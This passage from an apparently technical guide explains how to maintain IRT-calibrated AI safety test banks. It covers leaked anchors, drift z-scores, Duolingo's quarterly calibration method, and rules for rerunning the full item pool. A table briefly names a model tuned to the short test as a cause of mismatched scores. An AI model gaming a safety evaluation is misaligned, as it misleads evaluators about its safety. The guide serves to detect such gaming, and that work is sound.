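Anchor 5 has become much easier for new models, perhaps because it leaked. If the evaluator had also used it for the link, B would have been 1.65, and the average new model would have looked 0.15 safer than it is. Leaked anchors can make a whole generation of models look better. This is a strong reason to keep anchors private and to leave out any whose difficulty has changed relative to the others.

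An evaluator can also place a new item directly on the old scale by giving it to old open-weight models, whose weights haven't changed. This isn't possible with students, because they learn and forget between tests. The method makes the evaluator less dependent on anchor items, but it doesn't show how the new item behaves on new models.

With a few dozen new models, the easiest change to detect is a change in difficulty. The evaluator estimates each model's ability from the other items, adds up the models' chances of passing the item, and compares the total with the actual number of passes:

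z = (observed passes − ΣP) / √(ΣP(1 − P))

Suppose the old curve predicts that 26 of 40 new models will pass an item, with a standard deviation of 2.8, but 36 pass. Then z is about 3.5. If the evaluator flags items whose z is above 3 or below -3, a 25-item test with no drift would raise a false alarm in about 7% of rounds. Errors in the old parameters raise that rate. A change in discrimination takes far more data to detect, so the evaluator may have to combine several rounds.

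### The Duolingo English Test as a working model

Duolingo already does this kind of maintenance for its English test. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for updating the item parameters without refitting the model to all the past data. They applied it to four consecutive quarters of test data, each with tens of thousands of items and hundreds of thousands of test-takers.

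They fit each quarter separately and then link it to a reference quarter. Before linking, they drop anchors with unstable estimates. They also make a provisional link, remove the 10% of anchors that fit it worst, and repeat this up to five times. For the final link, they compare the anchors' whole curves, give more weight to anchors with more responses, and limit the influence of any that still disagree. They repeat the linking for 200 plausible sets of item parameters so that the results reflect the uncertainty in the link.

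Next, they combine the quarterly estimates for each item, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Each estimate already includes a prior, so a plain weighted average would count the prior several times, and they correct for this. The correction matters most when data are scarce, as they are for safety tests. Suppose an item's log discrimination is 0.7 in one quarter, with a standard error of 0.3, and 0.3 in the next, with a standard error of 0.4. Both fits used a prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A plain weighted average gives a discrimination of 1.74, but counting the prior only once gives 2.06.

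When an item has too few responses to estimate its parameters well, Jewsbury and colleagues predict those parameters from the item's features. A safety evaluator could try the same with features such as the type of harm and the kind of disguise.

The combined estimates agreed closely with a single fit to all four quarters. The correlation was 0.998 for difficulty and 0.991 for the logarithm of discrimination, after the researchers excluded the 1.9% of parameter estimates that did not converge. This shows that updating in stages can replace a complete refit when there is plenty of data. A safety evaluator with 40 new models a quarter can use the same procedure but can't expect that accuracy. Refitting everything also takes little computation with so few models, so the most useful parts to copy are the screening of anchors and the fallback for items with little data.

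Between refits, the evaluator can score new models with the existing parameters. Patel and colleagues tested this by leaving out each of their 47 configurations in turn, refitting the items and scoring the omitted one. The omitted configuration's estimated ability changed by at most 0.063. This supports using existing parameters for one more model of a familiar kind, but not for a new generation of models. After a refit, the evaluator should rescore the older models and label the results with a version number so that nobody compares scores from different versions of the scale.

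### When to rerun the full pool

Some results should lead the evaluator to rerun all the items, either on one model or on a group of models. The cut-offs below are reasonable starting points, and the evaluator can adjust them after seeing how much the results normally vary.

| Result | Possible cause | What to run |
|---|---|---|
| A model's random sample differs from the short test's prediction by more than two standard errors | Tuning to the short test, or a weakness that it misses | Full pool on that model |
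| A model fails person-fit again on a fresh random sample | Unusual behaviour during the test, or drifted items | Full pool on that model |
| A model's ability is beyond the difficulty of nearly all the items in the short test | The short test can't measure it precisely | Full pool on that model |
| A fifth or more of the anchors drift in one round | A leak, a changed judge or new safety training | Full pool on a mix of old and new models |
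| The short test no longer beats random sets of the same size on new models | The items' discrimination or the models' range of ability has changed | Full pool on a mix of old and new models |

For the first row, suppose the short test predicts that a model would pass 90% of the pool, with a typical error of 4.7 points, but the model passes only 77 of its 100 random items. The random sample has a standard error of 4.2 points, so the standard error of the difference is about 6.3 points. The 13-point gap is just over two standard errors, so the evaluator should run the full pool. If the errors are roughly normal, using two standard errors as the threshold will lead to about two unnecessary reruns for every 40 models. That is practical for single prompts, but for agent tests the evaluator may prefer to draw a second random sample before running the full pool.

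A change of judge can look like drift in every item at once, so the evaluator should first rescore stored responses with the new judge, which requires no new model queries. If the scores barely change, the judge isn't the cause of the apparent drift. If they change a lot, the evaluator can refit the items on the rescored responses before deciding whether to run the models again.
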